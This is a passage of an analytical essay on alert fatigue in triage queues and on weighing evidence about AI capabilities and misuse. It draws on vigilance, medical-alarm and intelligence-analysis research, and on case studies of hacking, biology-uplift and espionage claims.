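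A mild response has two weaknesses. A suspect whose account is paused knows that someone is watching and may delete evidence or move to another service, so quiet observation may be more useful when a user seems to be part of a larger group. Mild measures are also easy to overuse. If the team with 58 flags a week paused every flagged account, it would lock out about 50 innocent people to stop nine real cases. At one point each, that may be worthwhile, but only if the pauses last no more than a day. With 30 checks a week, the analysts would get to barely half of the accounts, and the rest would stay locked until someone had time. A pause should therefore expire automatically unless an analyst renews it.

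## What does a flood of alerts do to the people who read them?

The calculations so far mostly assume that an analyst who checks a real case will recognise it, however many false alarms came before. Long queues make recognition less likely. People tend to call this alert fatigue, a term that covers at least four effects: attention drops over a long watch, people overlook things that seldom occur, they stop answering alarms that are usually wrong, and some of them burn out. The remedies differ, since a rest break can restore attention but can't fix an alarm that is wrong nine times in ten.

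### Long watches

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) traces the research on long watches to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements.

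Shalev describes the results in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants missed far more skips after the first half hour and did not recover while they kept watching, even in sessions that lasted two hours. Those who rested for half an hour after the first half hour recovered fully. Having to listen for a phone call as well made one group worse overall, but they improved sharply when the caller urged them to try harder. Warning another group that an aircraft had entered a danger zone made no difference.

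*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports an early drop in accuracy of about 10%. In later experiments, accuracy usually stopped falling within 35 minutes.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Tired observers may become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or they may notice signals just as well but want to be surer before reporting them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this dispute through 75 years of experiments. In the 1970s most of the evidence favoured the second explanation. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions then found that the ability to tell signals apart had declined in the vast majority, but researchers have since challenged that result too. Daydreaming complicates the question because a daydreaming observer reports nothing, which in the data looks like a mixture of poorer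 detection and greater caution. Feedback should help an observer who has become too cautious, and a break should help one who has stopped looking. Mackworth found that either could reduce or remove the decline.

An alert in an analyst's queue stays on the screen until someone deals with it, unlike a signal on Mackworth's clock. The analyst's work is also more varied, which may help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments with six to 36 sources of signals in which performance fell little or not at all over several hours. People still missed many signals throughout. The clock results therefore apply best to someone watching a live feed, and only loosely to someone working through written complaints.

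### Rare targets

Rarity is probably the bigger problem for a triage queue. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening tasks like this, unlike in the older vigilance experiments, the image stays up until the person moves on. That makes screening tasks a closer match for an analyst's queue.

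A particular target can be rare even when targets in general are common. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on a phone game in which players screen luggage for 78 banned items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of that gap may come from unfamiliarity, since players had seldom seen the rarest items. Analysts have the same difficulty, so one who finds real privacy complaints every day could still overlook the year's only report about a pathogen.

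FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* describes a simulation of video surveillance in which participants missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and 25% when 25 appeared. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offer a less worrying explanation. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and start answering too fast, even when they have seen the target. Participants who could correct their last answer caught these mistakes. If this were the only cause of missed targets, an undo button would solve the problem.

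An undo button probably isn't enough to stop analysts from missing rare threats. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their responses in a harder luggage search, and they still missed many rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most of the misses to wandering attention, which an undo button cannot fix. Closing a case also tends to take more than one keystroke, so analysts have less chance of dismissing one through a mistaken keypress.

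Trained experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 cancers and 50 normal cases into the ordinary workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

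The invented team in the last section could check 30 of its 58 weekly flags, of which about 15% were real. If its analysts missed 16% of the real cases they looked at, as Wolfe's participants did when targets were about as common, they would find just under four a week instead of four or five. The stricter filter raised the share of real cases to about 29%, so analysts should also overlook fewer of the real cases they see. The earlier arithmetic left out this second advantage.

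### Alarms that cry wolf

People also learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton examined experiments in which people worked on another task while alarms went off. About 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. The rest answered nearly all alarms or nearly none.

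Matching of this kind is wasteful. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real and nobody can tell which. Someone who answers 25 at random finds about six of the real ones. By the threshold rule in the last section, they should answer all 100 if a 25% chance justifies a response, and none if it doesn't. Answering a quarter never beats the better of those two options. In practice, people usually have some clue about which alarms are real, so being selective makes more sense.

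Experienced staff who have good information besides the alerts may not show the effect at all. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues analysed 495 warnings of possible collisions at five US control centres. About 45% of the warnings were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at the centres with more false warnings left more of them unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true warnings or responded later. Controllers often redirected the aircraft before the warning sounded, because they could see the traffic for themselves. An analyst who has only the alert lacks that advantage.

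### Burnout

Burnout is a state of exhaustion, cynicism and reduced effectiveness that long-term stress at work can cause. It develops over months, so a half-hour break is unlikely to cure it. The evidence that alerts cause burnout is weak. IT Brew's *Why cybersecurity professionals should practice mindfulness* (2025) cites a survey by the professional association ISACA, in which 66% of security staff found their jobs more stressful than five years earlier. But this finding is about stress rather than burnout, and staff have other reasons to feel stressed, such as fear of losing their jobs after a breach.

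Management may affect analysts as much as alert volume does. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) discusses earlier fieldwork in SOCs that traced burnout to managerial problems, including how managers assess analysts. Some SOCs judge analysts by the number of cases they close. If a team halves its alerts but keeps that measure, its analysts may be just as unhappy.

Industry surveys of alert volume provide little evidence of how it affects analysts. One survey of 282 security leaders, which The Hacker News covered in September 2025, concluded that alert volumes had reached unsustainable levels. But leaders don't usually read the alerts themselves, and even an accurate count of alerts would not show whether analysts on busy teams make more mistakes than those on quiet ones.

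### What hospitals have tried

Hospitals offer better evidence, because researchers can watch what staff do when an alarm sounds. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015), Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the alarms, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, but nurses with very sick patients may also hear more alarms and respond more slowly because they are busier.

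Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a heart ward in Boston whose monitors sounded for minor changes in heart rate and then reset themselves. Staff silenced some of these alarms and upgraded others so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms fell by 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, and the team found no harm to patients from the change. Serious events are rare on a single ward, so this before-and-after comparison is too small to show whether patients became safer.

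Doctors also dismiss most of the drug warnings that prescribing software gives them. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. But an override can be correct. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Karen Nanji and colleagues judged that about 53% of the overrides they examined were appropriate.

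Much of the harm from a flood of alerts seems to come from repetition. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*. The clinicians accepted fewer reminders as they received more, particularly when the same reminder kept returning for the same patient. The researchers found no steady decline in responses to newly introduced alerts, which suggests that clinicians had not simply become desensitized to them.

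Sorting warnings by severity may help. Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 29% of warnings at the hospital that presented them in tiers and 10% at the other. They accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but the first hospital's software did not let them continue past these warnings, so the 100% is little evidence of their attention.

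Forcing people to comply with an alert can also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Brian Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert almost completely blocked them from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Clinicians who received it dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the alert delayed treatment that four patients needed, so the trial ended early.

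None of these studies shows that patients did better with fewer or stronger alerts. The case for cutting hospital alarms is mostly that staff respond more readily afterwards, which is plausible but leaves out any problems the silenced alarms would have caught.

### Inside security operations centers

Research on security analysts relies more on interviews. Ndichu and colleagues define loss of decision quality as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift, but the main academic evidence they cite for it is analysts' own impressions.

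Those impressions come from Alahmadi and colleagues, who surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate.

When the researchers asked what a false positive was, the answers varied. Many of the false positives were what one analyst called benign triggers, alarms that correctly detect something harmless. For instance, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java goes off constantly at companies that knowingly run them. A more accurate detector would not remove these alarms, because they are already correct. Analysts instead need information about the organisation. One team spent a long time on a surge of strange network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool, even though the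 networking staff sat right next to them. At an AI company, a filter might correctly flag a conversation about nerve agents that turns out to be a toxicology lesson.

The ambiguity may explain why an earlier interview study by Faris Kokulu and colleagues (2019) found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts trusted alarms they had designed themselves and had little respect for commercial products that gave no reason for an alarm. Some analysts who worked for outside customers passed on doubtful alarms as a precaution. The researchers recruited through senior managers, mostly at security firms, so their results are better for understanding these views than for estimating how common they are.

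In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at one European SOC half an hour to judge six past cases from their own systems. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were right, but only 22 came with a correct explanation. In one case, an alarm about ordinary activity by software developers, 11 analysts decided correctly but only one could explain why. Several analysts said they lacked information that was available in the logs or the database of company equipment. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted who would explain a case well.

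The 83% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because an analyst who dismissed every case would have scored 67%. That figure relies on the study's summary, which lists four of the six cases as false alarms, though a footnote contradicts this for one of them. On the two undisputed attacks, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24. Explanations were marked strictly, and an analyst who copied the tool's own description got no credit. The test is weak evidence about fatigue because it included so many real cases and lasted only half an hour.

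If an analyst cannot say what settled a case, a colleague who reviews it after it closes has to start again. The analyst would also struggle to choose a review trigger for a case on watch, because they don't know which new fact would change their mind.

Analysts may rely on intuition partly to save effort. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts in five SOCs and found that they alternate between careful and automatic work to cope with the load. *Mindful balancing* (2024), a master's thesis that appears to use the same interviews, describes careful attention as limited, with analysts falling back on habit when it runs out. Interviews cannot establish that attention works this way. Still, some alternation seems sensible, since an exact duplicate needs less thought than a new kind of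 complaint. But the habits can become too broad. Ndichu and colleagues list some that leave blind spots, such as skimming by severity score or suppressing whole categories of alert.

### Designing the shift, the queue and the alert

Laboratory experiments strongly support breaks for people who watch a live feed, and the breaks can be short. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in detection. A team could also alternate half an hour of live monitoring with other work, though more screen work may not restore attention as well as rest does. The case for scheduled breaks is weaker when analysts work through a queue at their own pace, but breaks take little time and staff are unlikely to object.

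Managers can also stop judging analysts by the number of cases they close. The evidence that this reduces burnout comes from fieldwork in a few SOCs, not trials. But the measure rewards analysts for closing cases too quickly, which is a good reason to drop it either way.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This effect appears in both laboratories and clinics, though nobody knows its exact size for written alerts. The best-supported aim for the queue is therefore to raise the share of real cases among those that analysts see. Filtering out more harmless signals does this, provided the filter does not remove too many real ones.

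Another way is to plant test cases in the queue and tell analysts afterwards whether they caught them. The results so far are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Making people answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found in 2026 that test cases with feedback improved detection. In breast screening, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having every image screened twice.

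Planted cases also take analyst time. If three of a team's 30 weekly checks are tests, it has 27 left for actual flags. Analysts who used to recognise 70% of the real cases would have to recognise more than 78% for the team to catch more of them than before. A second reading takes even more time, so it makes sense only for closures where a mistake could be very serious.

The hospital studies support using a few clear levels of severity and repeating the same warning less often. Alerts that block people from continuing change behaviour most, but Strom's trial is a good reason to reserve them for cases where a delay is much less dangerous than a mistake. An AI company might, for example, use software that prevents anyone from closing a report of an imminent attack until a second person has read it.

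Alerts should also include the reason they fired and the facts an analyst would otherwise have to look up, such as who owns the account and whether the same thing happened last week. Analysts consistently ask for this, and the test by Moosmann and colleagues suggests that they often fail to find such facts under time pressure. The evidence is limited to analysts' opinions and one small study, however, and a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a false alarm.

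Two other changes take so little effort that they are reasonable to try on weak evidence. An undo button would let analysts reverse the hasty closures that Fleck and Mitroff describe. A one-line field for the fact that settled the case would make closures easier to review. If each entry takes a minute, a team that checks 30 flags a week would spend half an hour on them. Nobody has shown that writing the line improves the decision, and if managers do not read the entries, analysts will probably paste in the same phrase for every case.

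## How should claims about capabilities and misuse be weighed?

An analyst who notices the one alarming report in the queue still has to decide how far to believe it. Intelligence agencies have worked on this problem much longer than AI companies have. Their analysts also rely on partial evidence from sources who may be mistaken or lying, and in several of their best-known failures, the agencies already had the right evidence.

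### Warnings among the noise

The standard example is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, which the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied in a 1962 book. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, American officials had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert. Planners also found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win. Wohlstetter called the mass of incomplete and conflicting reports "noise", and concluded that analysts could not pick out the important ones. Their job looks easier in hindsight than it was because we now know which reports mattered.

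The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that raising the alarm on weaker evidence cannot abolish these failures, because a more sensitive warning system raises more false alarms, which bring on the cry-wolf effect. One of his examples is Israel in 1973, where the military command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. After being wrong in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who saw little danger, and in October he failed to persuade his colleagues.

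An analyst who never raises the alarm can be right most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every prediction of war, and reputedly boasted that he was only wrong twice. He would have been right in about 96% of those years, but his two errors were presumably the world wars.

Betts thought most of the usual remedies were impractical or created new problems. For instance, a team that assumed the worst about every signal would have to act on its whole queue. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the resulting paradox that major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always present beforehand.

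Limiting damage is a more attainable aim than predicting accurately, and Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA, gives it priority. By that standard, a team can be right to act on a claim that turns out to be false, provided the burden of responding was small compared with the risk. A successful warning can also look false afterwards, because an attacker who learns that the target is ready may call off the attack.

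### Grading the source and the content

British naval intelligence devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War to grade reports, and NATO still uses it. Each report gets a letter for the source's record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the content, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F means the source can't be judged yet, and a 6 means the same for the content.

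In the invented queue, the analysts might grade the router post B3, because the researcher has usually been right before and the claim is possible but unconfirmed. The anonymous email about the stabbing would start as F3. If the analysts find the messages it describes in the user's account, they would change the number to 1 but keep the F, because nobody knows who sent the email.

Two separate grades are meant to stop analysts from treating a good reputation as confirmation. But people tend to give matching grades, such as A with 1 or B with 2, so the second grade often adds little. They also interpret the grades inconsistently. In the 1970s, US army captains used the codes in two different tasks, and in about a third of cases their answers in one contradicted or failed to support their answers in the other. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain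 evidence*, allowed for such differences by first asking each participant what probability a grade such as C3 implied. A triage team could do the same exercise once and agree on the numbers.

Ratings of F (the source's reliability can't be judged) and 6 (the information's accuracy can't be judged) need particular care when the subject is AI. A first-time whistleblower has no track record, and a new capability may have nothing to compare it with. An analyst who starts with the highest-rated reports (A1) and works down will leave these until last, although they are among the most likely to contain something new.

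### How far evidence should move a belief

A grade doesn't show how much a report should change anyone's mind. To work that out, the analyst estimates how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the router claim is right, which is odds of 1 to 9. She asks the researcher for the exact prompt. If the claim is right, she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will receive a prompt that works on a test router. If it is wrong, she puts that chance at only 10%, perhaps because the test is faulty. The likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so a working prompt raises the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%.

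If no working prompt arrives, the ratio is 20/90, and the probability falls to about 2%. With the invented figures used earlier, a team should close a signal below about 7% and act without further checks above about 40%. One email to the researcher is therefore enough to decide what to do, whether or not a prompt arrives, while an hour spent reading other people's opinions of the post might not change the probability.

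Analysts can also use likelihood ratios to allow for the claimant's interests. A company that sells a model benefits when people think it is powerful. Suppose the company would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it had only a modest improvement. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the announcement alone raises a 10% probability of a breakthrough to only about 14%. But a company may also play down a capability, because a dangerous model can bring regulation, lawsuits and delays. Its silence is then weak evidence that the model is safe, and an admission that the model is dangerous is stronger evidence than a boast about its power.

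Critics have interests too. A security vendor may sell more if a rival's tool looks useless, and a commentator who has called something hype for a year may not want to change his mind. These interests don't make a claim false. The analyst only has to ask how likely the same person would be to make the claim if it were untrue.

### Rival explanations

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is a method for comparing several explanations at once. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). An invented table for the router claim might look like this:

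| Evidence | Only the new model can do it | Older models can do it too | The attack doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video shows the attack succeeding | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| An older model writes the same code | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| The researcher sells router security software | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row fits every explanation equally well, so the analyst deletes it. She then adds up only the negative scores in each column, which gives −2, 0 and −1. The second explanation ranks first because it has the least evidence against it. She checks whether the ranking depends on one or two doubtful scores and writes down what future observations would change it.

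The strangest part of the method is that it ignores positive scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes a case in which an explanation with four pieces of strongly supporting evidence and one strongly against it ranks below another with almost no support and one piece of mild evidence against it. The method also doesn't account for base rates or define "consistent".

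Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) or whatever approach they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given the size of each tribe and 12 facts about him. ACH did not make them more accurate. Their probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, the probabilities for the four tribes added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

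In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' written notes. The most probable tribe was chosen by 36% of those using ACH and 33% of the others. Only 12% of those using ACH took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 52% of the others. Only five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed Heuer's rule of ignoring supporting evidence.

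The ACH group was, however, much better at recognising which facts were useful, and 60% of its members checked whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, compared with 4% of the others. A table might therefore help a team choose its next check even if it doesn't improve the final estimate. It is less dependable as a record of how someone reached a decision, because 36% of the ACH group reached conclusions that did not match their own tables.

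Because real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, such as a "likely" link to a gang or a tip from an informant with a C3 grade. Participants using ACH again did no better on any of the tests of consistent reasoning, though these participants were not professional analysts. Karvetski and Mandel also cite an earlier experiment in which people using ACH counted two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, much like treating copies of one rumour as confirmation.

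### What does improve judgment

Simple arithmetic helped the British analysts more than ACH did. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. If someone gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, so each loses five percentage points. This adjustment cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

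Some of that gain is little evidence of the analysts' wisdom, because averaging random numbers reduced the error to a similar degree. But averaging the analysts' estimates also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random numbers did not do. Most of the reduction in error came with the first two or three people. For a close and serious case, a team could ask two analysts to write down their probabilities before they talk to each other, and then average them.

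The best evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and the organisers scored them against what happened. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Less than an hour of training in probability, which included starting from base rates, made forecasts roughly 6% to 11% more accurate. People who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone, and the best forecasters in one year mostly stayed good the next.

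These results may not carry over fully to AI claims. Tournament questions had clear answers within months, while a claim like "the model can help attackers" may never have one. Teams can narrow that gap by rewriting the claim as a question with a date, such as whether a second researcher will reproduce the router attack by the end of the month, and then scoring their forecasts. *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel, Barnes and Richards, 2013) scored 1,422 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. Later work by Mandel and Barnes found that such forecasts were underconfident, so moving them closer to 0% or 100% removed much of the bias. Another team might be overconfident and need the opposite correction, which it can only learn from its own record.

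Training in Bayes' rule also seems to help. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel cite, intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two explanations and then had to choose one. The share who always chose the explanation they had called more probable, across eight problems, rose from 53% before a short course to 83% afterwards. Their choices became more consistent with their stated probabilities, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

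### Watch lists

A claim with a middling probability often belongs on watch. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical model based on Pearl Harbor, treats this as a choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more as the situation changes. Military analysts have long prepared for this choice by listing indications, the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as moving fuel to the border. They write the list in advance so they don't have to decide during a crisis whether a movement of fuel matters.

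An AI team can do the same for each claim it watches. For the router claim, the trigger could be either a second researcher's success or a doubling of scans for that brand of router within a week. The entry should name the person who will look. It should also set a date on which the case closes if neither has happened, so that the watch list doesn't become a second queue that nobody reads.

Each trigger should also state the result that would set it off. Of the 25 analysts who used ACH in the British experiment, 18 listed a total of 68 things to look for in future. Dhami and colleagues judged that 27 of these could have counted for or against the analyst's conclusion, depending on the result. "Test an older model" is a sensible plan, but it becomes a review trigger only when the analyst adds that the case moves to "act" if the older model fails.

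### A leap in hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and claimed that the model showed "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises Anthropic's claim that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

On that first day, almost all the evidence came from the company. Only organisations in Project Glasswing could use the model, so most outsiders could not test it. Withholding a product costs sales, which makes the claim more credible than one made at an ordinary product launch, but it also attracts attention. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes an early reader who thought the claim seemed overhyped and wanted to know what part humans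 had played in the results.

The most useful quick check would have been to give Mythos and an older model the same known flaws and budget, then count how many working attacks each produced. These attacks are easy to verify because each one either takes control of the test machine or doesn't. Someone with access could have run a small version in a day or two. An outsider could at least have asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, was running such a test.

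AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" over earlier ones and reported significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. However, Tom Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that AISI could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

In June, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence for two parts of the claim separately. It found strong evidence for one part, a leap in exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts,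 while no other model had completed it.

The evidence for a leap in finding flaws was much weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also funded the search with up to $100 million of free usage. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. Mythos initially found one minor flaw in curl's heavily tested code and raised four false alarms.

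Some of the public argument came from people comparing different things. A few early tests used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others were too easy to show a difference between the models. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put himself at "50/50" on that question after people accused him of being too alarmist. A single probability is hard to interpret when only half the claim has strong support. An analyst who had split the claim into two entries on the first day, each naming the version tested, could have given them different probabilities.

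Maintainers of widely used software were justified in acting on the first day. Suppose that preparing to patch faster has a downside of 10 points and avoids 200 points of harm if the leap is real. Acting is then worthwhile if the claim is more than 5% likely to be true, and it surely was. Faster patching would also be useful if the claim were false, because other models were improving quickly too. A regulator considering permanent restrictions on such models did better to watch, since Anthropic had already limited access and an independent test was likely to follow soon. An AISI result that clearly separated the released version from older models would have been a sensible trigger for action.

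Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 had launched without a wave of successful attacks. This is some evidence against the worst predictions, but the argument is much weaker for Mythos in its first months, when few attackers had access to it and defenders were hurrying to fix what it found.

### Help for novices in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Models were already doing well on written biology questions, but nobody knew how much good answers would help someone with no laboratory experience.

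No quick check could have settled that, because a realistic laboratory trial takes months. Another written exam would have repeated what the earlier ones showed. The most informative small check would probably have been to ask novices to try one harmless practical step, such as growing cells, half using the model and half using ordinary web search. A few dozen people would reveal only a very large effect, but an effect that large is what would justify an emergency response.

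*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the full trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. Both groups started with little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. About 5.2% of those with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or roughly four people against five.

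Because so few people finished in either group, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, and it therefore doesn't prove that AI gives no help. By a rough calculation, the result is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the success rate. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 28%. The group with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of those differences was statistically significant.

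*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and with it they matched or beat human experts on several tests. But AI made no clear difference on a long written virology task.

The two results are compatible because AI may explain a procedure well and still be unable to help someone whose cells keep dying for reasons they can't describe. An analyst who saw only one of the headlines could find this out in ten minutes by reading what the participants had to do. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which were more than six months old when the results came out. It is good evidence about those models but much weaker evidence about current ones, particularly those that can look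 at a photo of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

In May 2025, limited action was justified, in the form of safeguards that block a narrow range of dangerous requests. These safeguards inconvenience some students and researchers, but the harm they might prevent is so large that even a small probability of it is enough to justify them. The February trial was a reason to keep the existing safeguards and hold off on further restrictions while watching for new evidence. A good trigger for review would be a repeat of the trial with current models in which clearly more novices finish. The February trial could not rule out a worrying effect, so it was not enough to close the case.

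People who make claims about capabilities and misuse may benefit from either alarming or reassuring results. A startling result about hacking can help sell a security product, while a reassuring result about biological weapons can greatly benefit an AI company. Analysts should therefore check reassuring reports as carefully as alarming ones, even though nobody will complain if they don't.

### An espionage campaign run by AI

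In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how attackers had used the company's model to break into organisations' systems. Within a day or so, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80% to 90% of the work and had targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

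Security researchers soon complained that Anthropic's report gave outsiders too little to check. Reports of this kind usually list technical traces, such as the network addresses the attackers used or digital fingerprints of their files, so that other defenders can search their own systems. This one did not. The complaint about the report's usefulness is fair, but the missing list is only modest evidence that the attack didn't happen, because a company may hold back traces to protect victims or an investigation.

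It helps to weigh the claims separately. The claim that someone misused Claude to attack other organisations was fairly credible on the first day, because Anthropic could read the logs and was admitting that its safeguards had failed. The link to the Chinese state depended on intelligence that outsiders could not see. The 80% to 90% figure was the hardest to assess, because it depends on how the work is counted. For example, a person who spends ten minutes choosing a target may do 1% of the steps but make the most important decision.

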